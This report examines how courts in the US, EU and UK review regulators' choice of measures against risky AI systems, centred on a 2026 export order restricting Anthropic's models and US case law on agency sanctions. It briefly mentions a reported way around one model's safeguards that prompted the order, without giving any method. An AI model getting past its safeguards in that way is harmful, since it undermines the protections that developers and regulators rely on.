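# How courts should review technical regulators' choice of measures against risky AI systems

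## What can regulators do about a risky AI system, and what does a court check?

In judicial review, judges check whether a public body has acted within the law. Some form of it exists in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It applies to technical regulators, which are public bodies given power over a field such as medicines, road safety or nuclear energy because they have or can obtain specialist knowledge of it. These regulators have begun to act against artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and companies have begun to challenge those actions in court. A regulator that finds an AI system dangerous can usually choose from several measures, and a company that receives a harsh one will often argue that a milder one would have been enough. This report is about how closely judges check that choice and how closely they should.

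### From a warning to a ban

The mildest formal measure is a warning, which takes nothing off the market and carries weight mainly because harsher measures can follow. In August 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, wrote to a company whose app used AI to screen older people for fall risk and early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The company had registered the app as equipment for measuring exercise. In its letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), the FDA told the company that screening for disease was a different use, for which it needed to apply to the agency before marketing the app. The FDA also objected to the words "FDA Approved" on the app's store pages, because it had not approved the app. The company had fifteen business days to reply. If it failed to fix the problems, the FDA could seek seizure, an injunction or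 financial penalties without further notice.

A demand for information requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A week later the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies, a step that can come before a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

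The next step is a fine. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, €5 million. A corrective order tells a company to change something specific. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the conditions on which rival AI assistants could reach users through WhatsApp. The order applies for up to three years while the Commission investigates. That was a competition case, but an order to repair a safety fault also requires a specific change.

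Access restrictions limit who may use a system. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

A withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and a recall also reaches the copies that customers already have. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an example of an actual recall, we have to look to cars. In December 2023, after a federal safety investigation, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the US to change the software of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla sent the update over the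 internet, and the owners kept their cars.

Bans are the harshest measure. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators made that ban, and a regulator applies it by ordering a particular system off the market. When a company sues, it normally disputes the regulator's order against its system.

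The order from mild to harsh is only approximate. A recall that requires just a software update may cost a company far less than a fine, and a three-week restriction may do more damage than either if customers leave.

### Who holds these powers

The US has no general AI regulator, so agencies act where an AI product falls within a field they already govern. The FDA regulates only some AI health tools as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. In September 2025 it ordered seven AI chatbot companies to report on matters such as how they limit harm to children, and in October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The Commerce Department controls exports. States can already restrict who uses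 AI, what it does and where, according to Scribner's *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (2026).

In the EU, a single statute, the AI Act, covers AI systems, and several bodies enforce it. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale in each country, enforce the Act locally and take complaints from anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach (European Commission, *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*). Data protection and competition authorities keep their older powers, which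 they used to impose the Replika fine and the WhatsApp order.

The UK has no AI statute of this kind. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and other bodies deal with data protection, medical devices and competition. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X on 12 January 2026, after reports that X's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people (Ofcom, 2026). The Commission began investigating X over Grok the same month, under a different law.

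Some measures need a court's approval before they take effect. The FDA must go to court to seize a product or obtain an injunction, and Ofcom must do the same to make internet providers block a service. Most of the difficulty concerns measures that a regulator can impose alone, where the company has to comply first and sue afterwards.

### The questions a court can ask

A company can challenge a measure on several grounds, which differ in what a judge has to know to settle them.

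One ground is that the regulator lacked the power to act. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. If Ofcom fined the maker of such a chatbot under that Act, a court would cancel the fine without considering how much harm the chatbot had done. Judges are used to disputes like this, which are about the meaning of a text. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must decide such questions for themselves and may not simply accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

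A court can also ask whether the regulator had its facts right. It can quickly establish whether the FDA had approved the SeniorLife app, but no document can show how often a new model will help criminals once millions of people use it, because that is a forecast.

Courts also check procedure, and a regulator that skips a required step can lose even when it was right about the danger. Before the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose AI model, EU rules require it to notify the provider of its preliminary findings, hear its response and let it submit evidence. Ofcom must likewise issue a provisional decision, with the evidence behind it, and let the company respond before making a final decision.

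Regulators must also state their reasons for acting in terms that a court can check. Reasons were at issue in two 2026 US rulings on the government's exclusion of Anthropic's Claude models.

Suppose a regulator passes on all of these points. It tested a health chatbot in 200 conversations, and in six of them the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. The regulator had the power to act, reported the tests accurately, heard the maker's side, and gave reasons for ordering the maker to withdraw the chatbot. The maker accepts all of this but argues that blocking questions about doses would have dealt with the risk in a day. Lawyers call such a step a less intrusive measure.

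The remaining dispute, about the choice of measure, is harder than the others. Legislation typically lists the available measures and gives only loose guidance for choosing one. The Commission spokesman's phrase about extreme cases is an example, since somebody has to decide which cases are extreme and what is necessary. That decision depends on predicting whether the block would work, how soon users would find a way round it, and how many would be harmed before then. A judge cannot find the answers in a statute or a transcript, whereas the regulator can at least make an informed guess. Yet the choice of measure may be the only question that matters to the company, because it determines whether the product stays on sale.

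### How closely judges look

The standard of review is how convinced a court must be that the regulator went wrong before it overturns the decision. Legal systems use different terms for these standards. The main ones are listed below, roughly from most to least deferential, and illustrated with the chatbot case.

- Unreasonableness is the traditional test in UK judicial review. A judge overturns only a decision that no reasonable regulator could have made. The withdrawal stands, since a sensible regulator might well pull a product that recommends dangerous doses.
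- Manifest error of assessment is the usual EU test for complex technical judgments, and only a plain error is enough. The withdrawal falls if the six dangerous answers came from a different company's chatbot.
- Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the usual US test, laid down in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency must have considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally. The withdrawal falls if the decision merely reports the six answers and never explains why they call for withdrawal.
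- Hard look is a demanding form of the same US test, in which judges follow the agency's reasoning step by step. The withdrawal falls if one of the agency's own engineers had written that the block worked and the decision has no answer to the point.
- Proportionality, a general principle of EU law that UK courts also use in human rights cases, requires a measure to be suitable, no harsher than necessary and not excessive for its aim. The withdrawal falls if the block would have protected patients equally well, however orderly the regulator's reasoning was.
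- Full merits review lets a court or tribunal decide the matter afresh. It can hear its own experts, conclude that the block is the better answer, and order that in place of the withdrawal.

The differences are smaller in practice than the list suggests, and the order can change. EU judges who apply proportionality to a technical decision often ask only whether the measure was manifestly inappropriate, which brings the test close to manifest error. A US judge can apply the "arbitrary and capricious" test leniently or strictly. It is more useful to distinguish tests of the regulator's reasoning from tests of the result. Under the US tests, an agency can lose because it explained a sensible measure poorly, and it can often fix this by giving a better explanation. Under full merits review, a good explanation does not save a measure that the tribunal thinks is wrong.

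### Record, stay, vacatur and remand

US courts normally judge a decision on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. In the chatbot case these would include the test logs, the maker's letters and the engineer's note. Neither the agency nor the maker could rely in court on a university study published a month later, whether it showed that the block works or that it fails. EU courts similarly assess a measure on the facts as they stood on the day of the decision. A regulator that acts in a hurry may therefore have to defend its decision with very little evidence.

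Cases take months or years, and a measure normally stays in force meanwhile. A company that cannot wait can ask for a stay, a court order that suspends the measure until the case is decided. US judges weigh how likely the company is to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not undo, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest. EU judges use a similar set of conditions. For a withdrawn AI product, the decision on a stay may matter more than the final judgment, because the product may lose its users before the company wins, while a stay would let a chatbot resume giving advice even if it is dangerous.

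A US court that finds a fault in a measure has two main remedies. Vacatur cancels the measure, and remand sends the matter back to the agency for a new decision. Judges often combine them, but they can also remand without vacatur, which leaves the measure in force while the agency corrects its reasoning. The equivalent of vacatur is annulment in the EU and a quashing order in the UK. A company that wins may still face the same measure again, since the regulator is often free to reach the same result with better reasons.

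### Expertise and speed against the risk of error

One argument for leaving regulators alone is that they know more than judges. The AI Office can demand technical documents and run its own tests on a model, and a scientific panel of independent experts advises it, according to Epthinktank's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). A judge has the file and both sides' arguments. The other argument is that regulators are already slow, and expecting to defend every sentence in court may make them slower. The FDA finished inspecting the SeniorLife app in March 2025 and sent its warning almost five months later. Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, but Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the investigation as open nine months after it began. That pace may be acceptable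 for a mislabelled app, but it is too slow for a model that strangers can use to attack computer networks on the day of its release.

But an unchecked power to switch products off is also dangerous. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, uses the Anthropic restriction as an example. The Commerce Department acted on reports that users could override one model's safety limits. Londoño objects that the government relied on verbal evidence, published no standard for a safe model, and left the company to negotiate in private to get the restriction lifted. Officials with such a power could use it to punish companies they dislike. Londoño does not want an FDA for AI either, but concedes that an FDA-style process would at least tie decisions to specific risks, require public reasons and allow appeals.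 The piece is opinion, and the government might have had secret evidence that justified the restriction. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell a well-founded emergency measure from a mistaken or spiteful one.

Regulators can also err by leaving a dangerous system alone, but courts review far fewer of these errors. A company forced to withdraw a product has a strong reason to sue and usually the money to do it. People harmed by a product the regulator left alone have a much weaker route to court, and US courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. If judges review measures more strictly, a cautious regulator can reduce its risk of losing in court by choosing a milder measure or none.

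## Which measures can be challenged in court at all?

The standards of review matter only once a judge has agreed to hear the case. Reviewability is the question of whether a court may examine a measure at all, and at what stage. It depends surprisingly little on how much harm the measure does. For example, US judges will review an order to clear dirt and rock from a building plot, but they will barely review an export order that takes an AI model away from users across the world.

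### Final actions with legal consequences

A company that wants a US court to review a federal measure normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows review of "final agency action". The Supreme Court set the current test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that a federal irrigation project endangered two species of fish, and had recommended minimum water levels in the project's reservoirs. Ranchers who expected to lose water sued, and the government argued that the service had only advised another agency.

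The Court applied two conditions. The agency must have made its final decision, so a draft or an interim step does not count. Its action must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or have other legal consequences. The advice on water levels met both conditions, because the agency running the project would have risked heavy penalties by ignoring it.

The requirement of legal consequences is the harder one for makers of risky products to meet, because financial loss alone does not satisfy it. If a regulator calls a chatbot dangerous and half its users leave, the maker may still have nothing to challenge, since its legal duties have not changed.

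### Warnings, orders and bad publicity

Warning letters usually can't be challenged in court. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), makers of ear candles, which people burn in the ear to try to draw out wax, sued over letters telling them that the candles were unapproved medical devices. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, dismissed the claim. The FDA's manual described warning letters as informal and advisory, and the agency had invited the makers to reply, so it had not finished deciding. The letters also didn't add to the makers' duties, because if the candles were illegal, they had been illegal before the letters arrived. The makers could still argue that the candles were legal if the FDA went to court to seize them.

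The same reasoning would defeat a challenge to the FDA's letter about the SeniorLife app. The company could apply to the agency, change the app, or carry on and see whether the FDA sued. Carrying on is reasonable for a company confident in its legal position, but an app store that reads the published letter may drop the app before any judge hears the case.

An order backed by penalties can be challenged in court before the regulator sues to enforce it. Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled in part of a plot in Idaho to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plot was protected wetland, ordered them to restore it and refused them a hearing. The government calculated that they could owe up to $75,000 for each day they failed to comply, and the EPA argued that they could not dispute the order until it sued to enforce it. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012) the Supreme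 Court unanimously held that they could sue without waiting, because the order imposed a duty to restore the land and exposed them to higher penalties, and the EPA had nothing left to decide.

A corrective order to an AI company could be challenged in court for the same reasons if it imposed a duty and a penalty for ignoring it. The Court went slightly further in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). It allowed a challenge to an official finding that land contained protected waters, because the opposite finding would have shielded the owners from federal enforcement for five years.

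Courts usually review a regulator's demand for information when the regulator asks them to enforce it. The FTC, for example, cannot itself punish a company for refusing a subpoena like those it sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. It has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections then.

Companies have had the least success when challenging publicity. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit rejected respirator manufacturers' challenge to a government guide for asbestos workers. The guide recommended only the most protective types of mask, although officials had certified others for the same work. The manufacturers expected to lose sales, but their certificates remained valid, and the court found no legal effect to review. If an agency advised parents to keep their children away from a named chatbot but ordered nothing, the chatbot's maker probably couldn't challenge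 that advice under the APA either.

### Decisions to leave a product alone

People who want a regulator to act face a different obstacle, because US courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Supreme Court set out this presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after the FDA refused a request from death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas to stop those states from using drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which the agency had not approved them. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where to use its limited staff and which cases it is likely to win, and that judges have little to measure those decisions against. An agency that does nothing is also not using force against anyone, and much of what courts do is protect people from official force. The justices compared the refusal to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

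The presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce can be overcome if a statute tells the agency when it must act, or if the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to giving up its duties. An agency that refuses a petition for a new rule must also defend its reasons in court, as the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). None of this would help a parent who wanted the FTC to order one companion chatbot off the market.

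### Non-binding acts in the EU and the UK

The EU courts draw a similar line. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows them to annul acts of the EU institutions, but not recommendations or opinions. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice asked whether an act had binding legal effects that clearly changed the applicant's legal position. IBM lost because it had challenged a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its case before it decides. Belgium lost in 2018 when it asked for a Commission recommendation on online gambling to be annulled. A national court can still ask the Court of Justice whether a non-binding act is valid. In 2021, the Court examined the European Banking Authority's guidelines at a French court's request.

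A measure's name is a poor guide to whether it can be challenged in court. Under the AI Act, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the word suggests a recommendation, a formal request of this kind would probably count as a binding act because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

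EU data protection law also gives complainants more access to court. Someone whose complaint a data protection authority ignores or rejects can sue it in a national court, although the authority has some discretion to decide that no corrective measure is needed. The AI Act does not expressly provide a matching right to sue market surveillance authorities over the complaints they receive.

UK judges have no rule as strict as the one in *Bennett*. They have reviewed official guidance, and in 1987 they accepted that they could review the private panel that policed company takeovers, even though the panel had no statutory powers. But they often refuse to hear a case while a regulator's own process is still running, so X would probably have to wait for Ofcom's final decision before challenging the investigation into Grok.

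### The letter of 12 June 2026

The export restriction on Anthropic's models would easily have passed the finality test, yet it was almost immune from review. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while a small group of trusted partners used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

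The order covered foreigners living in the US, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau had often sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

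Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation fits badly, because Lutnick restricted all foreign nationals and named no military-intelligence use.

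The essay also questions whether anything had been exported. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Claude receives only answers to their questions, not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to a technology was not in itself a release. The department would probably reply that a rival can ask a model vast numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers. The essay answers that reverse engineering can also reveal how software works, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exclude the compiled form in which programs normally run.

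Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal basis at least plausible, because the regulations also cover information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But Rozenshtein doubts that remote use of a model is itself an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

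The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Officials had received a report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, that other companies' publicly sold models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. A person familiar with the company told Fortune (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026) that the company hadn't heard of any national security threat until the order came. The same article describes several calls before the order between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials.

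Ordinary review would have produced an administrative record showing who had warned whom, and when. Instead, four House members, two from each party, questioned the Commerce Department themselves in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of risk, whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

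Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had added a filter to block the reported method and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required their approval for a release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded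 officials.

### What the export statute leaves to the courts

The letter imposed a duty at once, with penalties for disobedience, much like the order in *Sackett*. The obstacle to review was a clause of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), which exempts functions exercised under the Act from two groups of sections in the APA. Sections 553 to 559 cover procedure, including public consultation on new rules. Sections 701 to 706 give people the right to sue and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The clause makes two exceptions, one for hearings before the department imposes a civil penalty and one in the rules about foreign boycotts, but neither would have helped a company that obeyed the letter.

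A company can still claim that the department acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little such a claim helps. In 2020 the Commerce Department accused Changji, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from US exports. Changji denied the accusation and argued that Congress had told the department to list companies that threaten US security in specified ways, such as spreading weapons or supporting terrorism, and that human rights abuses were not among them.

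A claimant has to show that the agency broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake about a statute or the facts is not enough, so the judges did not ask which reading of the Act was better. Another provision let the department take any other necessary action that the law did not prohibit, and the judges found no prohibition. They deferred further to the department because the case concerned foreign policy and security. Earlier the same month, the court had rejected a similar claim by FedEx, which objected to rules that made it liable for customers' illegal exports even when it did not know of them. The Supreme Court took an equally narrow view of ultra vires claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

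Ultra vires claims do sometimes succeed. The law blog Notice & Comment describes how the D.C. Circuit held the Postal Service, which is also exempt from the APA, to its statutory duties. But Congress had given the Postal Service definite instructions about supervisors' pay, whereas it wrote the export statute in much broader terms.

*Changji* would weaken most of the criticisms of the June letter. One is that the letter does not match § 744.22, but that section is a regulation, and the judges doubted that an agency acts ultra vires by breaking its own regulations. Another is that using a model is not an export, but a challenger would have to show that the agency patently misread the law. If the APA applied, judges would decide the meaning of "export" themselves under *Loper Bright*. That ruling widened the gap between export orders and other federal measures, because it made ordinary review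 of legal questions stricter but did not change the exemption of export orders from the APA.

A company's best argument might have been procedural. The four House members noted that § 4817 requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. If officials skipped those steps, they may have violated a specific command of the statute. The department could answer that it was using its separate power to send "is informed" letters, and a judge following *Changji* might well accept that.

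Constitutional claims can also be brought, because the clause excludes only the APA. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a company with Chinese owners to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision, but the D.C. Circuit still held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic, which had received no details in writing, could have asked for the same. A company might also claim that officials violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Anthropic had challenged that exclusion in court, with mixed results.

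The last possibility is to disobey, wait for a penalty and then contest it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to try this when the order is backed by criminal sanctions.

### The customer's lawsuit

The only reported lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5. Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order, and said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and its emergency economic powers. Legion also invoked a statutory protection for "informational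 materials", which Congress wrote to keep books, films and similar works outside economic sanctions.

Legion faced obstacles to suing that Anthropic would not have faced. The letter was not addressed to Legion and did not restrict American customers, so the government could argue that Legion's loss came from Anthropic's decision to cut off all its users. *Bennett* suggests an answer. The ranchers in that case were also harmed through an intermediary, and the Court let them sue because the advice the intermediary received had in practice dictated what it did. Anthropic's decision was similarly forced if it really could not tell its American users from the others.

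No ruling in the case appears to have been reported, and a judge may never reach these arguments. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and the department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. But a government can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct at issue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List, and the Supreme Court held that they had to show the conduct was not likely to start again. Legion could point out that on 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements, though that was before the full withdrawal. Courts also make an exception for measures that end too soon to be litigated, but the plaintiff must show that it is likely to face the same thing again.

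An order can therefore last 18 days, deprive customers everywhere of a product and end without any judge having considered whether it was lawful.

### Requests that leave nothing to review

While negotiating with Anthropic, the government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, this time without issuing an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. The company agreed, which postponed the general release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a developer announcing such an arrangement and calling it a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Axios adds that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

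A court probably could have done little about this request. It created no legal duty, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. If it came from the White House, as some reports said, the APA would not apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency, and courts treat the President's close advisers in much the same way. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor whose model worried officials, so the request had some of the force of an order.

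The Constitution sets some limit on this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, since the association could point to a regulator with power over the insurers and a threat aimed at speech. An AI company would also have to show both coercion and an attack on expression, and it is uncertain whether judges would see a delay on security grounds as an attack on expression. Users would find it even harder to bring such a claim. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a case about official pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the government, rather than the companies' own reasons, had led to the removal of their posts.

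### Do officials choose the tools that courts see least?

Critics of this uneven coverage argue that it gives officials a reason to prefer measures that judges cannot review. A public rule takes months and invites a lawsuit, an "is informed" letter takes effect the same evening and gets hardly any review, and a telephone call leaves courts nothing to review. The government accepted part of this argument in *Sackett*, when it warned that the EPA would use compliance orders less if people could challenge them. The Court replied that this might be true, but that the same would be true of any measure opened to review.

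Export control offers some evidence that officials stretch powers that courts review only weakly, although they also stretch powers that courts review fully. The Commerce Department had maintained versions of the Entity List for years before it began adding companies for human rights abuses in 2019, and it added many more after that. Changji objected that this went beyond the purposes Congress had set for the list, but the court applied a narrow test and let the expansion stand. In June 2026, the department used export powers to control access to an AI model for the first time, on a legal theory that specialists found strained.

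The events of June 2026 do not show that officials were trying to avoid judges. A wish to act quickly explains their choice equally well, because the clause that blocks court review also frees the department from consulting the public. Just Security suggests that the department may have had no other tool, because the administration was unwilling to adopt broader AI safety rules. According to Sacks, officials started with the request, the measure that reaches courts least often, and moved to a formal order only when it failed. Officials also went ahead with the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude even though it could be challenged in court.

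Companies also have reasons to stay out of court. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Fortune (2026) reports that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. A lawsuit could have lasted longer than the 18 days of talks, and would have antagonised the people who decide on licences. If full APA review had been available, Anthropic might still not have sued, but it could have credibly threatened to during the negotiations.

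The effect on other companies does not depend on anybody's motives. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of one-off actions can become an unwritten rule. Hoefer points out that the department chose, without saying so, between restricting only models that can do something new and restricting any model with a sensitive capability, even if others already have it. The broader approach could cover nearly every advanced model. A judge reviewing the order under the APA would have required the department to explain its approach, and other developers could have read the explanation.

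### The case for keeping some measures out of court

There are still serious reasons for the exemption. Officials may be relying on intelligence sources that they cannot describe in public. They also have to weigh how allies and rivals will react, which judges are poorly placed to do. Delay also matters more than usual because, as Hoefer writes, a government cannot "un-export" a capability once it has spread. If a judge suspended an order for two weeks and the order later proved justified, no ruling could repair the damage. Moloney (2025), writing before the Anthropic order, argues for protecting the bureau's authority because its experts identify foreign companies that might divert US technology to dangerous uses, but concedes that its decisions often lack transparency.

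These reasons justify judges in being cautious, and perhaps in refusing to suspend an order before they have heard the case, but they do less to justify a complete exemption. Judges already read secret evidence in private in other security cases, and *Ralls* shows that they can order disclosure of only the unclassified part. The exemption is also unusual. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, observed that the 1979 predecessor of the present statute was the only major export law that excluded APA review of the department's decisions.

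Some orders also need more secrecy than others. Lutnick's letter concerned a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic had already seen a demonstration of the reported flaw, so a court could have examined the facts behind the June order without learning much that the company did not already know. The case for exempting an order based on an intercepted message from a foreign army would be much stronger, but § 4821 treats the two orders alike.

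## How much freedom do US courts leave an agency to choose its sanction?

A company that obtains ordinary review under the APA can argue that a milder measure would have been enough. US judges usually call the measure a sanction or a remedy, and since the 1940s they have mostly left the choice to the agency. Courts have added some limits, and in the past few years they have made the outcome depend more on whether the agency wants to collect money or stop an activity.

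### Overcoats and cattle scales

Two Supreme Court rulings from 1946 established that courts should generally defer to an agency's choice of sanction. In one, *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, had ordered two electricity holding companies to dissolve. Congress had told the SEC to simplify such corporate groups, but the companies argued that a reorganisation would be enough. The Court upheld the order because Congress had trusted the SEC to choose the means. Judges could intervene only if the choice was "unwarranted in law" or "without justification in fact".

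In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC*, the FTC ordered a company to stop calling its overcoats Alpacuna, because it found that the name misled buyers into expecting vicuña, an expensive South American wool. The Supreme Court agreed that the FTC had wide discretion, and that judges should not interfere unless the remedy had no reasonable relation to the deception. But it sent the case back, because a trade name is valuable and the FTC had not properly considered whether adding a few explanatory words beside it would cure the problem. The FTC could still reject that milder remedy after considering it.

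Lower courts now usually quote the Supreme Court's *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co* (1973). Glover ran a stockyard in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and sold farmers' livestock on commission. In 1964, 1966 and 1967, federal investigators found that it had recorded animals at less than their true weight, which left farmers underpaid, and warned it informally. After they found the same thing in 1969, the Department of Agriculture began formal proceedings. A hearing examiner concluded that the false weighing was intentional and recommended suspending the company's registration for 30 days. The official who made the final decision reduced the suspension to 20 days and ordered the company to stop the practice and keep accurate records.

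A federal appeals court accepted that Glover had broken the law and left the two orders in place, but it cancelled the suspension as "unconscionable". It reasoned that the department normally suspended only companies whose violations were intentional and flagrant, and that a less intrusive measure, the order to stop, seemed enough to end the practice when combined with the bad publicity.

The Supreme Court restored the suspension by seven votes to two. Congress had let the department suspend any violator "for a reasonable specified period", with no exception for careless ones and no requirement to treat similar cases alike. The official had explained that he was suspending Glover because it had ignored earlier warnings, and the evidence showed that it had. That was enough to justify the suspension in law and in fact. The appeals judges had gone beyond their role by deciding whether publicity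 and an order to stop would have worked equally well, which was a question for the department.

Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought the appeals judges had applied the right test but described it badly. If they had called the suspension "arbitrary", he wrote, the Supreme Court would not have taken the case. He warned that the ruling moved agencies' decisions "one step closer to unreviewability" and would make judges wary of correcting unfair ones.

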